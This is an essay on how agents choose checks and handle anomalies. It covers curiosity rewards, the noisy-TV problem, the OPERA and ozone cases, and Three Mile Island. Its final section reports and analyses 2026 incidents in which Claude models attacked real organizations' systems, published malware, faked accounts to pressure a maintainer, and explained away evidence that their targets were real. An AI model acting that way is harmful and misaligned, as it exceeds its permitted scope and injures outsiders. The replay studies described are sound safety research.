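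The calculation covers only the explanations on the agent's list, so a check that would expose an unlisted cause may appear worthless. It also evaluates each check separately, so it can underrate a check that makes another one possible. Finding out which branches the shop has would not by itself reveal anything about the copy, but it would let the agent look up each branch's settings.

### How well language models choose checks

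Checks that a language model suggests without calculating anything tend to be less informative than those the calculation picks. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested how well models choose the next experiment in three areas of biology, with 512 test cases in each. The researchers compared models that only named an experiment with methods that used a trained model, Ibis0, to estimate the outcome of each candidate and picked the one with the highest expected gain. The best of these methods gained about 2.5 times as much information as the best model that only named an experiment. In one of the three areas, the leading methods were statistically tied. A version of Ibis0 also measured the gains, which may have favored the methods built on it.

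People seem to do a rough version of this calculation. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models a person as keeping a few hypotheses in mind and picking the experiment with the highest expected gain. This model reproduced patterns in human choices that a language model on its own did not. Giving the model of human choices more computing power eventually made it match people less closely, presumably because people consider only a few hypotheses.

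Training can teach a model to ask better questions, but the skill may not carry over to other tasks. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), researchers trained a language model on the questions and beliefs of a program that always chose the question with the highest expected gain. The model showed no comparable improvement on a task they left out of the training. An agent trained to investigate databases might therefore be no better at investigating a strange invoice.

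An agent can get some of the benefit by filling in a table like the first one above before it runs anything. A check is useless if every cell in its row is the same. This method takes no arithmetic, but none of these studies tested it.

### Rewarding an agent for being surprised

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, faced the problem of choosing what to investigate long before language-model agents existed. In many games, the program gets no points until it completes a long series of correct actions, so it learns nothing by acting at random. One solution is to add a reward for curiosity.

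The simplest version rewards prediction errors. The agent looks at the screen and chooses an action. A second network predicts what the screen will show next. The agent then sees the real result and receives a reward that grows with the error:

reward = −log p( φ(next screen) | current screen, action )

where φ is a compressed description of the screen. This reward is the surprisal of what the agent saw. Meanwhile the predictor trains on the same experience, so familiar places gradually stop paying and the agent has to go somewhere new.

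Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. One version still scored better than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and an agent playing Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. The agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The researchers suspect this worked so well because game designers put new things where players are supposed to go.

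### The noisy TV

Rewarding an agent for surprise fails when what it observes is permanently unpredictable. An agent in front of a television showing static can never predict the next image, so it keeps earning rewards for watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last one. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, but agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still reached the reward reliably after enough training.

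An agent working at a command line could make the same mistake with a log of random session names, which are as improbable and uninformative as the order ID.

### Three remedies

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) fed each screen the agent saw into a network with fixed random weights, and trained a second network to predict the output. The output is meaningless, but it is always the same for the same screen. The second network is accurate on screens like those it has trained on and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty.

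A prediction can fail because the predictor has seen too few similar cases, because the outcome is random, because the predictor lacks information or is too simple, or because training hasn't found the best predictor. Only the lack of similar cases signals novelty, so the researchers wanted to isolate that cause. Using a fixed target that the predictor can copy rules out randomness and missing information.

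OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that the method averaged 10,000 points over nine runs of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which earlier agents often scored nothing and an average human scores 4,700. It also calls the method "immune to the noisy-TV problem". That claim proved too strong, because a television that keeps showing new images keeps producing unfamiliar inputs.

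Another remedy rewards learning progress, which is the improvement in the agent's predictions. Static earns nothing because the agent never gets better at predicting it, and a mastered room earns nothing because there is no improvement left to make. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use

reward = expected error before the last update − error now

A separate network estimates the expected error before the update. In a test with images of handwritten digits, some images followed one another predictably and others at random. The reward for both kinds fell to zero after about 150 steps. An older method that tries to estimate the noise and subtract it took about 400 steps, and favoured the random images until then.

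Hou and colleagues also tested several methods on a simulated car in a valley. They divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many bins each method reached. In a noisy version, the agent could take an extra action that replaced its observation with random numbers.

| Reward | Bins reached without noise | Bins reached with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
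| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Noise reduced coverage by 38.5% for random network distillation and by only 12.4% for learning progress. But learning progress explored less than several other methods when there was no noise. Its lead with noise is also uncertain, because each average comes from five runs and its results varied widely. Hou and colleagues call robust exploration under noise an open problem.

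The remaining remedy is to reward Bayesian surprise, so that the agent is rewarded only when an observation changes its beliefs. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin and starts with no view about how often it lands heads. Each toss has about 1 bit of surprisal, however long the agent watches. But the expected Bayesian surprise falls from 0.28 bits for the first toss to 0.007 bits after 100 tosses with 50 heads, so the agent loses its incentive to keep watching, as it should. However, the agent needs a full set of probabilities over possible models of its world, and Hou and colleagues note that computing these takes a lot of computation for anything as complex as images.

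All of these methods need many repetitions. Learning progress is undefined until the agent has made a prediction, learned something and predicted again. An agent with one strange order can't measure its progress on the order itself, but it can track whether its checks change its beliefs. If three checks in a row haven't changed them, the agent may be looking at random noise.

Curiosity can also guide which memories an agent learns from afterwards. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents that “Self-Reflect” Perform Better in Changing Environments* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers put a red ball into the empty virtual room of an advanced AI agent. The agent hardly reacted, while a mouse in a similar box soon went to investigate. The agent had been relearning from randomly chosen memories, most of them of an empty room. When the researchers made it favour its most interesting memories,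 it approached the ball much sooner. The same change raised the best score in Crafter, a survival game in which people score about 50, from about 14 to 19.

### Automated discovery guided by Bayesian surprise

Language models have made Bayesian surprise easier to use because researchers can measure a model's beliefs before and after an experiment by prompting it. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset but no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and earns a reward if the result changes the model's belief in the hypothesis.

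To measure a belief, the system queries the model several times on whether the hypothesis is true and counts the answers. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are "true" before the experiment and 9 of 10 are "true" after it. The system adds one imaginary answer of each kind to the first set, which gives a starting belief of 3 in 12, or 25%. Adding the 10 later answers gives 12 in 22, or about 55%. The belief has crossed 50%, so the result counts as a surprise. The counts reflect how consistent the model's answers are, not how much evidence supports them, so querying it more often would make the beliefs look firmer without any new data.

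The system organizes its hypotheses as a tree, with each new hypothesis building on earlier results. It mostly extends branches that have produced surprises, but sometimes tries neglected ones. Across 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses per dataset, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods.

When the researchers rewarded findings that measurably changed the model's beliefs, annotators with degrees in science or engineering were also surprised by 67% of the findings. The figure was only 11% when the reward was for findings the model called surprising, 15% for those it called interesting, and 21% for those it called useful. Measured belief change was therefore a much better guide to what surprised people than the model's own description of its reaction.

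The original system compared every result with what the model believed before the search began. If it found that richer households save more, a later finding that households with higher salaries save more could count as a second surprise. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking what it believed about a new hypothesis. The average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses fell from about 85 to 53, a drop of 37.5%. Showing the earlier results removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. Human experts independently judged that earlier findings already pointed to 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

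Giving the search the corrected reward did not help by itself. The researchers also had to filter out hypotheses that earlier results had already settled and favour those least like anything tested before. Together these changes raised the number of surprises that survived the correction by 31%. An agent investigating an incident needs the same correction. Once it knows that the shop switched to the copy this morning, a hundred more fresh orders are no longer surprising and don't each need investigating.

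A reward for surprise is still a poor fit for most investigations. When the lookup in the shop's settings finds nothing, the belief that the database is live falls from 5% to 0.5%. *AutoDiscovery* would give no reward for this change because both figures are far below the 50% line, even though the deletion is now ten times less likely to destroy a live database. An agent should value a check for what it could settle, even when it will most likely find nothing wrong.

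### How experts investigate

Expected information gain assumes that somebody has already listed the explanations. Research on human experts deals more with where explanations come from.

David Woods, a cognitive engineer, studied people who supervise complex processes, such as nuclear plant operators and space shuttle mission controllers. In Woods's account, an event needs explaining when it differs from what operators should expect, given everything they know is affecting the system. If a pump has failed, they should expect the pressure it maintained to fall. If the pressure stays steady, that needs explaining, because something else must be holding it up. An alarm that only compares pressure with a fixed limit would sound when the pressure fell as expected and stay silent when it unexpectedly held steady.

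Woods also argued that operators often have to make a system safe before they know what is wrong, because the process keeps running while they think and one fault sets off others. The system's response then gives them evidence about the cause. An agent can do the same with the shop's database. Making the copy read-only for a minute would protect its contents and might reveal a program trying to write to it. But it would also break orders if the copy were live, so a test that changes the system needs more care than one that only reads it.

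The psychologist Gary Klein studied how firefighters, nurses and military commanders make sense of unclear situations. In *A Data-Frame Theory of Sensemaking* (2007), Klein and colleagues use the word "frame" for a person's working account of a situation, which may be a story, a map or a plan. A few striking facts suggest a frame, which then determines what else the person looks for and what counts as a relevant fact.

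When a fact doesn't fit a person's frame, they can extend the frame to cover it, or question the frame and look for what else it gets wrong. They can keep the frame by explaining the fact away, which is right for a faulty sensor but can turn into fixation on a first explanation. They can also compare the frame with a rival, or abandon it and build another from facts they had dismissed.

If the agent frames the database as "a disused test copy", it notices the age of the tables and ignores the list of connected programs. If it then tries the frame "a backup that took over this morning", it has a reason to check whether the main database failed. Trying a second frame therefore gives the agent new checks as well as a new explanation.

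Klein and colleagues favour making an early guess and testing it hard, rather than keeping an open mind and collecting facts until an answer appears. This agrees with the mathematics, since a check has an expected gain only if there are explanations that predict its result.

Another reason for an agent to write down its predictions before it runs a check is that it may otherwise miss how surprising the result is. *Learning From Surprise* (Munnich and Ranney, 2019) treats surprise as a signal of how hard something is to explain, and reviews evidence that people lose this signal once they know the answer. In one study, people learned that 145 Americans per million had died in traffic in 2005 and estimated the rate for 2010. The rate had fallen to 106, but 79% of them thought it had risen. They were typically "very surprised" by the true figure, whereas people who saw it without guessing first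 were only "slightly surprised".

Munnich and Ranney also describe how people sometimes rebuild their beliefs around a fluke or a deception, and sometimes make the opposite mistake of rejecting a true finding because they can't make sense of it. Two famous scientific anomalies show how hard it is to tell in advance which mistake to guard against.

### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, seemed to travel faster than light. The neutrinos went from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector under Gran Sasso in Italy, 730 km away. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to travel that far. The neutrinos appeared to arrive 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have, which would make them faster than light by about 1 part in 40,000.

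*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) draws on 15,223 neutrino events. That many events made a statistical fluke very unlikely, but they could not distinguish fast neutrinos from a faulty clock, since both would make every neutrino look early. The OPERA team had also checked and rechecked its work, according to New Electronics' *Neutrinos do not exceed speed of light, latest experiment shows*. Late in 2011 the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same result. This ruled out a mistake about when in a pulse each neutrino had set off, but not a faulty clock, because the new measurement relied on the same timing system.

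By February 2012 the team had found two possible faults in that system. Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012) explains that they would have had opposite effects. An oscillator that helped to synchronize the clocks might have made the journey look too long, so correcting it would have made the measured speed even higher. The other fault, a problem with a cable connector, would have made the neutrinos look too fast, and the physicist Matt Strassler wrote at the time that it reportedly explained the whole 60 billionths of a second. An investigator who stopped at the oscillator would have found a real fault but wrongly concluded that the neutrinos were even faster than first measured.

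The best evidence came from equipment that did not share the suspected fault. In March 2012 a neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, timed neutrinos over the same route and found none faster than light (Johnston, 2012, *Hope for superluminal neutrinos continues to fade*). In June, CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2012) announced that four experiments at Gran Sasso, now including OPERA, had all measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light, and attributed OPERA's original result to a faulty part of its fibre-optic timing system.

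The physicists responded in proportion to the evidence. They had strong reasons to suspect an error, because the result contradicted relativity and several earlier measurements. But they had no checks left that could find one, so they published the anomaly and asked others to examine it.

### Low ozone readings over Antarctica

Scientists nearly missed a real discovery because of the same suspicion of equipment. Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light, and scientists measure the ozone in Dobson units, each equal to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick. In the 1950s, spring values over Antarctica were around 300 units, according to NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere. By the early 1980s, scientists expected pollution to reduce total ozone by only about 1% a decade.

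In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, report that NASA's software flagged suspect ozone readings but kept them in the records. Their account differs from the popular story that the software threw away the readings that showed the ozone hole, and that nobody noticed until British scientists published theirs. The software compared readings with a set of standard ozone profiles, none of which went below 200 units, and flagged readings far outside that range as unreliable. RealClimate, a site run by climate scientists, puts the threshold at 180 units.

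In June 1984, the team processed the data for October 1983 and noticed within hours that the software was flagging far more Antarctic readings than usual. They first suspected the satellite, which was well past its planned lifetime. But a failing instrument should have produced strange readings elsewhere too, and readings from the rest of the world were normal. They then compared the data with ground measurements at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's figure.

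The ground measurements were wrong because staff at the South Pole had read the wrong channels on their instrument, and the station's scientists later withdrew the figures. The NASA team had chosen a good check, because the two explanations predicted very different results, but the faulty figures supported the wrong explanation. The team didn't treat the result as final. In October 1984 it received new measurements from the South Pole, which confirmed that the low readings were real, and in December it submitted a summary to a conference.

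By then the British Antarctic Survey had its own evidence from ozone measurements its scientists had made from the ground since 1957–58. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, their spring values had been falling since the mid-1970s. They published in May 1985, before NASA presented its results. They could have settled the matter sooner. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of the scientists, had asked NASA by letter whether satellites could confirm readings of about 200 units. The letter went to a centre that didn't handle the satellite data, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone passed it on to their centre.

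In both cases the scientists first suspected their equipment, which was right for the neutrinos and wrong for the ozone. They learned this by comparing the anomaly with a measurement that would not share the suspected error. The agent at the shop could use the payment records for this comparison. But a single contrary check shouldn't always settle the question, because the check can be faulty too.

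### When to stop

An agent can always think of another query, so an investigation needs a stopping point. The agent can consider the surprise explained when one explanation has predicted the result of a check that competing explanations predicted incorrectly, and also accounts for the size of the original surprise. The loose cable, unlike the faulty oscillator, met this standard once other detectors' measurements had matched the speed of light, because it could account for the full 60 billionths of a second.

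The agent can also stop investigating when all the explanations that are still likely lead to the same action. If only a dummy order and a wrong clock are left, the agent doesn't need to know which one is true before deleting the copy, though it should mention the clock to the developer. The acceptable chance that the database is live depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort checking would take.

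The agent should stop without an answer when no available check would give different results under the remaining explanations, or when several well-chosen checks have not changed its beliefs. Setting a limit beforehand also helps, because an agent in the middle of an investigation can easily justify one more step. For example, *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes a diagnostic agent that asks questions until the answers cover enough of a fixed list of topics, and only then makes a diagnosis. Such a rule is easy to inspect, but it measures topics covered rather than information gained, so the agent may keep asking after the answer is clear or stop just before the question that matters.

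The program built by Molineaux and Aha shows how an agent can stop looking for an explanation and record the cause as unknown. It searched through at most 50 successive changes to its account of events, which took less than ten minutes in their experiments. If nothing fitted, it recorded that an unknown event had made a particular fact true, narrowed down when this must have happened, and carried on with its task. After several such records, it compared the circumstances and tried to work out what triggers the event. It could also drop a rule learned this way if the rule later led to false predictions.

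A useful record of an unexplained surprise contains the observation, the time, the checks and their results, and the explanations that are still open. It should also list what would reopen the question, such as a second fresh order. The agent should not write "probably a clock error" if it never checked the clock, because the next reader may mistake the guess for a finding. Recording the order as unexplained doesn't make it safe to delete the copy.

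Old records can also make a new anomaly look ordinary. A NASA satellite had occasionally measured very low ozone over Antarctica as early as 1970, and nobody knew whether those values were errors. Bhartia and McPeters write that these earlier measurements made a reading of 200 units in 1983 unsurprising by itself. The year-after-year decline in the values was new. An agent that finds a similar case in its notes should therefore check whether anyone explained it, and whether such cases are becoming more common.

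## Explaining evidence away: human operators and the 2026 Claude incidents

Even a good check doesn't help an agent that can explain away any result. People often hold on to a mistaken view of a situation by finding a separate excuse for each observation that doesn't fit. In 2026, some of Anthropic's Claude models did much the same while breaking into real computer systems.

### How people respond to data that don't fit

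In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, Clark Chinn and William Brewer (1993) drew on the history of science and psychology research to list seven ways people respond to data that contradict a theory they hold. The table applies these responses to the fresh order in the shop's database.

| Response | What the agent might think |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Nothing, because it carries on without considering the timestamp |
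| Reject the data | The server's clock is wrong |
| Exclude the data from the theory's scope | Timestamps are the server team's business and have no bearing on whether the copy is in use |
| Hold the data in abeyance | The order is odd, but somebody will be able to explain it later |
| Reinterpret the data | The order is genuine, but an automatic test placed it |
| Change a minor part of the theory | The copy is unused, apart from one forgotten program |
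| Change the theory | The copy is in use |

Only the last response involves giving up the belief that the copy is unused, but the other six aren't always mistakes. The OPERA physicists were right to suspect their equipment, and holding an oddity in abeyance is sensible when no check can settle it. The danger is that an agent can respond to almost any observation with one of those six. If it would explain away an order just as easily whether the timestamp was from last year, last week or two minutes ago, it can't learn anything from the timestamp.

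In *Fixation Errors* (1990), Véronique De Keyser and David Woods studied people who fail to revise their assessment of a changing situation as evidence against it builds up. Some hold on to one explanation, some try many but never the right one, and some remain convinced that nothing is seriously wrong. James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) recounts an earlier study in which Woods observed nuclear plant crews in simulated emergencies. The crews caught about half of their mistakes in carrying out a plan but none of their misdiagnoses, which someone from outside had to point out.

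### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes while the operators believed it was shut.

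The operators believed the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving the power that opened it, not whether the valve had closed. No instrument showed how much water covered the reactor core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. They had learned in training not to let this tank fill up. Steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank, so its level rose even as the system lost water. When emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut back the flow within minutes because they thought the system had too much water.

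Other signs pointed to a leak or a badly damaged core. The *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) shows how staff explained them.

| Sign | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|
| The pipe leading from the relief valve was unusually hot | The valve had been leaking for weeks, and it had opened briefly at the start of the accident |
| Some sensors in the core read more than 2,000 °F | Other sensors read far lower, so the readings were unreliable |
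| Pressure in the reactor building jumped in the early afternoon | An instrument or its wiring had malfunctioned |

Each explanation was plausible. The valve had probably been leaking, so a hot pipe looked normal, just as the old low ozone readings had made new ones look normal. But the operators needed a different explanation for each sign, while a loss of cooling water would have explained all three. The pressure jumped because hydrogen produced by the overheated core had burned.

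The operators stopped the leak at 6:22 a.m. by closing a backup valve, a suggestion usually credited to a supervisor who had just come on shift. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted. The commission also blamed the operators' training and the design of the control room, where more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. A valve like the one that leaked had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. The operators there recognized the problem after about 20 minutes, but nobody passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island.

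### A false statement about the internet

The light at Three Mile Island showed the command the control system had sent, not its result. In 2026 several Claude models received a similar false assurance during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, which is what the testers intended. But a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, and the models broke into real organizations' systems.

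Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a model alignment failure. It explained that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. The main evidence for this was the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated.

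Anthropic soon changed its view. At the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis of the three incidents and a brief account of a fourth it had since found. It conceded that its claims about Claude's beliefs had been too strong, since its only evidence was what Claude said it believed. It now calls the motivated reasoning "biased reasoning", which means reading evidence selectively in a way that favours what the agent is already doing.

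Written reasoning is still useful evidence, and Anthropic trusts it more than most of its other methods. But when a model writes "this is a simulation", that could be its reason for an attack or an excuse for one. To tell which, the researchers had to change the evidence the model saw and check whether its actions changed too.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in a single run. It reached the internet after about 30 actions, and by about the 70th it had decided to publish harmful software on a public site so that the fictional target would install it. Outside systems also installed the software, and the model used what it got from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

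Early in the run, Mythos 5 had noticed signs of the real internet and reasoned that publishing the software there would be a real attack and therefore unacceptable. It then convinced itself that the environment was staged, because the date was in 2026 and because it didn't recognize the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine. When security companies' scanners later installed the software, Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted parts of the exercise.

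Anthropic tested whether the model could recognize the evidence. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run, without the earlier context, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence that way in only about 1% of actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address the question.

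The gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model was working on its task and had no reason to keep commenting on whether the internet was real. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt, which said there was no internet access. An agent told this should need more evidence before believing that a website is real. The result still shows that the model could recognize the signs, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the mistake.

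In another experiment, the researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to 15% by about the 250th action and was near zero when the model published the software. The answers moved in the wrong direction, because the evidence that the internet was real had grown over the same period.

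Twice during the run, the model's context filled up and a summary replaced the earlier text. After the first summary, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm fell to near zero. After the second, it jumped to about 40% and then settled at around 30%. A summary might make an agent more or less likely to reconsider its earlier conclusions, depending on what it preserves.

The answers also depended on factors unrelated to whether the internet is real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. It was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than just after a harmless one (17%). Anthropic considers neither effect large.

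When the model did admit some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. The challenge made the higher figure harder to defend but contained no new evidence about the target.

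### Changing the evidence and replaying the run

Asking questions can't establish whether a belief caused an action. Resampling is better suited to this because it reruns the model from a chosen point in a past run, often after editing the evidence that came before that point. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have made it attack less often.

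The researchers added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, and replayed five turns. When the model was about to commit to its plan, these signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. At a slightly earlier point, it acted outside the test environment in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, whatever evidence it saw. In one replay, it noted that the site might be real and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

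Mythos 5's original reasoning may help explain this indifference. Five times, the model saw signs that the internet was real and noted that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. None of those steps was itself harmful, but an agent that reasons this way has stopped treating whether the internet is real as relevant to what it should do.

The researchers then added one line to a tool's output, stating that the address was a live machine on the public internet and not a replica. In these replays Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to carry it out. So the model would give up a real target, but only when the evidence was unambiguous. Real systems rarely come with such a label, so an agent usually has to infer where it is from ambiguous clues.

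In another experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many turns the model took between reading the reminder and reaching the harmful action.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model clearly understood the reminder, since it usually obeyed when the reminder was the last thing it had read. Within three turns, its own continued work undid more than half of the reminder's effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and suspects it also affected how the model interpreted new evidence. The same pattern appeared in the other two incidents Anthropic studied closely.

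Each of these replays began partway through a transcript. Where the earlier part already contained harmful actions, the model may have misbehaved partly because it was continuing them, so the replays can't show how often it would have started acting harmfully without them. Longer replays also used simulated tool results, and AI graders classified most of the outputs. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

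### A model that tested whether the internet was real

An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, made a more serious attempt to find out where it was. The machine it was supposed to attack had shut down automatically partway through the exercise. While looking for the machine, the model reached the internet and spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether it was real, running tests along the way.

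The results were mixed. Some websites had genuine security certificates, and one certificate matched a publicly known fingerprint. But a well-known public file store was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast for a real connection. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

A separate copy of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged that 66% of it pointed to the real internet. The original model had read 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and had taken no position on the rest. This is a fairer comparison than the one for Mythos 5, because the original model was also trying to work out whether it was on the real internet. The model usually repeated the mistake when the researchers replayed this part of the run, concluding 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

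Much later, after breaking into an outsider's systems, the model recognized the name of a real company and stopped. The July account described this as a hopeful sign that newer models might behave better. But when the researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. When they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it backed off every time. The model in the original run may therefore have drawn the right conclusion from the name by luck.

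Correct beliefs didn't fully solve the problem either. When the researchers showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it interpreted the evidence correctly and left those targets alone, but then always looked for other targets that might be simulated. It still had a task and no obvious way to finish it. When the researchers offered an approved way out, it often abandoned the task. An agent that keeps searching real systems for a permissible target will probably misjudge one eventually.

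The research model was more open about its reasoning than Mythos 5. When the researchers suggested that it had accepted evidence for a simulation too readily and explained away evidence against one, it at least partly agreed every time. In 28% of its answers, it also changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. The question was leading, so these answers are weak evidence that the model understood its own bias. But they suggest that asking at the right moment could have changed its conclusion in some cases.

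### A model that never questioned its permission

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After failing to break into its assigned target, it found and attacked a real company with almost the same name. Its reasoning described the website and its users as real. When asked whether the company was a real business, it answered yes 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said it had permission to access the system. Its usual explanation was that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organizers of the exercise.

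More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model already believed that. In replays, the model acted against the company's systems 69% of the time, and 67% of the time after the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. Adding a notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, almost all of it reading rather than tampering, and a firm note from the operator lowered it to zero.

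The model's reasoning raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of replays, and nothing in the task prompted it to do so. When the researchers asked who exactly had granted permission, and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model always conceded that it had no permission.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated strangers' machines as part of the exercise, but it never called the environment a simulation. Only 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that the machines were unrelated to its task. So the models could continue without telling themselves "it's only a simulation", though that was the most striking excuse in these incidents.

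### Was it reasonable to believe the prompt?

The models have a reasonable defence. The people running the tests told them something false, and an agent should usually trust its operators about its own environment. Security exercises often contain realistic details, because testers want to know what a model could do against real systems. Anthropic argued in July that a realistic target was therefore not clear evidence of a real one. The prompts also didn't state which systems were off limits. A document in the exercise had pointed Mythos 5 towards its plan, and Anthropic thinks that plan may have been an intended solution.

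Training may also have made "simulation" a sensible first guess. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training.

All this justifies a strong initial belief in the simulation, but not keeping it at full strength for nearly 1,900 actions. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even as its plan led it to do things that hardly belong in an exercise, such as looking for money to pay for a phone number. The defence also works only if the belief was the reason for the attack. In the replays, evidence against the belief changed what the model wrote about its target but had little effect on its actions, which suggests that the attack didn't depend much on the belief.

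The wording of the prompt still mattered. Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If an agent finds an open connection, the claim is false and the agent has to guess what else differs from what it was told. An instruction would still apply, and the open connection would give the agent no reason to reinterpret it.

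### What other investigators found

Another incident makes the configuration mistake look less important. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes security tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It described the maintainer as a simulated character.

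The institute investigated this case itself. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. They added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue with simulated tools.

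After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The 16 pieces of information thus had much less effect than the explicit instruction, whereas in Anthropic's experiment a single clear statement of fact was enough to stop the original plan. The edited summary still contained older text that contradicted the new information, which may have let the model rely on either.

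The researchers also examined the model's arguments. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often concluded from this file that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the test. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the file is hardly evidence either way.

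Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone should have produced some errors in the other direction. The researchers may have missed some of those, because the maintainer was real and a bad argument for a true conclusion is easier to overlook. However, Mythos 5 also used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

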